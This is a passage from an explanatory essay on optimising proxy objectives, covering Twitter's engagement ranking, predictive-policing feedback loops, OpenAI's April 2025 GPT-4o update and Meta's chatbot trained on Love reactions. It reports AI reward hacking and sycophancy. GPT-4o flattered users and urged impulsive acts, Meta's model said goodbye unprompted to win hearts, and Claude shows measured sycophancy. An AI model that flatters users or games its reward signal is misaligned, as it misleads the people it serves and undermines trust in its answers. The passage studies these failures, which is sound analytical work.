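On that last question, the algorithm's tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but its political tweets scored 0.18 lower. Those political tweets were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) and left readers with a worse opinion of the opposing side. If the chronological feed is the base policy and users' answers are the intended reward, the loss that defines reward hacking appears for political tweets but not for tweets as a whole.

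Twitter might not have considered even this a failure. Its internal experiments showed that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, and if the company wanted only that, it specified its objective correctly. Milli and colleagues chose to measure the gap against what users say they want.

They also simulated a correction by re-ranking each person's tweets by their answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users' stated preferences can therefore also be a poor objective if the aim is to reduce hostility. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such attacks reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. All these rankings used only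 about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected.

The audit doesn't show that the engagement objective alone caused the differences, because it compares two complete feeds. Errors in Twitter's predictions or its choice of which tweets to consider could also have contributed. To isolate the objective, Twitter would have had to run the same system with a different target. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them and may learn to post what it rewards. The audit could therefore understate the long-run effect on content. Lasting effects on readers are less certain. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

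### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice is called *sycophancy*. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

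OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with its published rules for model behaviour. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

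Several tests might have stopped the release:

| Test before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, but none used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI released the ChatGPT update because users in its trial responded favourably. Its user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so the trial partly measured the same signal that had been added to training. The expert testers' doubts were the only warning from a different source. OpenAI's first statement had already conceded that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

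By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI did not publish measurements of either version's sycophancy, so outsiders cannot tell how much the versions differed or how much of that difference each correction removed.

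The evidence about the cause is also limited. The update combined the new reward with newer training data and changes to memory, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs data as a test. The ratings probably contributed, but it is unclear whether they would have caused the problem alone.

### Training for Love reactions at Meta

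*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, provides a clearer test of the same idea. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a response. The intended objective was user satisfaction, and the researchers chose Love reactions as a substitute for it partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active.

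Only about one response in a thousand receives a heart (a Love reaction). Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million past responses, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict which would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts. None of those versions had been optimised for hearts, so the correlation might not hold for one that was.

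They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted Love reaction. Each user received one version at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
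| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The model's tone became more cheerful, and it began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model said goodbye each time. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned this association, even though saying goodbye earlier does not make users more satisfied.

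The goodbyes probably account for little of the rise in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, adding the word to another 2% of messages would raise the overall rate by about 2%, but the observed rise was 28%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone. It is unclear whether that made people more satisfied. Han and colleagues report no effect on retention in the live test, and their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

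They corrected this by using the lower weight. They report visible reward hacking only at 0.3, where the model repeated its goodbyes, but well over half of the increase in "bye" had already occurred at 0.1. Using the lower weight also lost about two thirds of the extra hearts. The smaller gain that remained is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, and they calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent, although the same person may have written many of them. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, but did not test this.

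### How a system shapes its next training set

If Meta trained its next reward model on reactions to the new chatbot, the records would contain more goodbyes and fewer examples of conversations that might have continued. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Patrols are meant to go where the most crime occurs, but the software can only predict where police will record crime, and police record more crime where they patrol.

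PredPol, a widely known predictive policing product, was based on the assumption that a crime temporarily makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does aftershocks. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran its published algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The Markup (2021) reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that the extra patrols would discover, the predictions moved further from the estimated rates of drug use, and the algorithm kept sending police back to the same places.

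This was a simulation, and no police force had used those predictions. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it avoided predicting drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Two years later, PredPol's founders studied records from Los Angeles and found similar overall arrest rates for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This finding counters the charge that the software was worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either sent police to the right places.

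*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with a simple model that leaves out prejudice by individual officers. Suppose a city has two districts and 1,000 patrols a month. A patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to B. The city intends to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would send 52.4% of them to B. It starts with an equal split, then each month divides patrols in proportion to the crimes recorded the month before.

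| Month | Patrols sent to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 52.4% | 48 | 58 |
| 13 | 75.8% | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 90.8% | 9 | 100 |

In the second month the split is exactly right. But each patrol in B then records more crime than one in A, and B has more patrols, so the ratio of B's recorded crime to A's grows by 10% every month. By month 25, B has eleven times as much recorded crime as A, although it really has 10% more crime.

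Ensign and colleagues prove that if the city instead keeps all its records and sends each patrol at random in proportion to those records, B eventually gets every patrol. In the example, though, B would have about 59% of patrols by month 25 and would not reach 90% for hundreds of millions of years. In practice, therefore, how quickly the system discards old records matters as much as whether the loop exists.

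A feedback loop can also preserve an old mistake without making it worse. If both districts had a rate of 10% but A began with 60% of patrols, police would on average record 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Patrols would again be split 60 to 40 the next month, and the records would seem to justify that split.

### Records that would break the loop

The simplest remedy is to record where patrols went. In month 13 of the example, police recorded 24 crimes on 242 visits to A and 83 on 758 visits to B. Dividing crimes by visits gives the correct rates, 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same result without changing the software, by randomly discarding records from each district in proportion to its share of patrols before the software processes them. This keeps about 18 of A's crimes and 20 of B's in month 13, which restores the intended split. When they simulated a year of PredPol using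 the Oakland data, its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct split, but with the filter the allocations fluctuated around that split.

Both methods require regular patrols in every district. By month 49, patrols would visit district A about ten times a month and record one crime on average, too few to estimate the district's crime rate with any precision. A city could avoid this by assigning some patrols at random, which would also show whether conditions in a neglected district had changed.

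Crimes that residents report are another source of data, one that does not depend directly on where police go. If residents reported crimes at the correct relative rates and the system gave these reports the same weight as the crimes police discover, B's long-run share of patrols would be 53.6% by Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the intended 52.4%. The error is larger when the districts differ more, and residents may not report crimes equally. If people in A reported half as large a share of their crimes as people in B, a system that used only reports would send B 69% of patrols.

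These remedies correct for the number of patrols but not for what officers do on them. If officers in B search more people per visit, they will find more drugs per visit even if drug use is the same in both districts. Dividing by visits then gives a precise but misleading comparison of drug use. To detect this error, the city would need a measure of drug use that does not depend on the police, such as the health surveys Lum and Isaac used.

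### What case reports leave open

Cases like these cannot establish how common such failures are. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the gap because they had the software's inputs, its target and patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product. OpenAI's failure became public because it was noticeable within days and the company chose to explain it. A system that does slightly worse than its predecessor on an outcome nobody records would go unreported. But many convenient targets may work well enough, and nobody writes those up either.

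The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used health-risk algorithms and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. This suggests that the cost target was standard in the industry, but not that every product had the same gap in illness.

Measured rates are more informative than individual incidents. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, unusually high rates among the subjects it examined. Sycophancy therefore persisted in another company's model a year after the GPT-4o update, but the figures do not show whether training on users' reactions caused it. To estimate how often convenient objectives fail, researchers would have to choose a sample of deployed systems before knowing how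 they perform, then measure the intended outcome for each.

The cases also rarely separate the harm caused by the objective from the harm caused by the data. Obermeyer and colleagues came closest by changing the predicted outcome while keeping the patients, inputs and training method the same. But cost, the original target, was a poor measure of illness partly because the records came from a health system in which Black patients received less care. The same target would have done less harm with records from a system that treated equally ill patients equally.

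Meta's experiment changed only the weight on one reward, so it shows what optimising for hearts did in that system, but not whether hearts are a bad measure of satisfaction or whether the people who give them are unrepresentative. Asking a random sample of users to rate a random sample of responses would help distinguish these explanations. If goodbyes scored no better than other responses, the association between hearts and goodbyes probably came from when people choose to give a heart.

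A fuller test would compare four versions of a system, one for each combination of old or new objective and old or new data. Even then, the amount of harm attributed to each might depend on which is corrected first. Suppose the original system causes 10 units of harm, correcting either the objective or the data reduces this to 2, and correcting both removes it. The objective then accounts for 8 units if the designers correct it first, but only 2 if they correct the data first.
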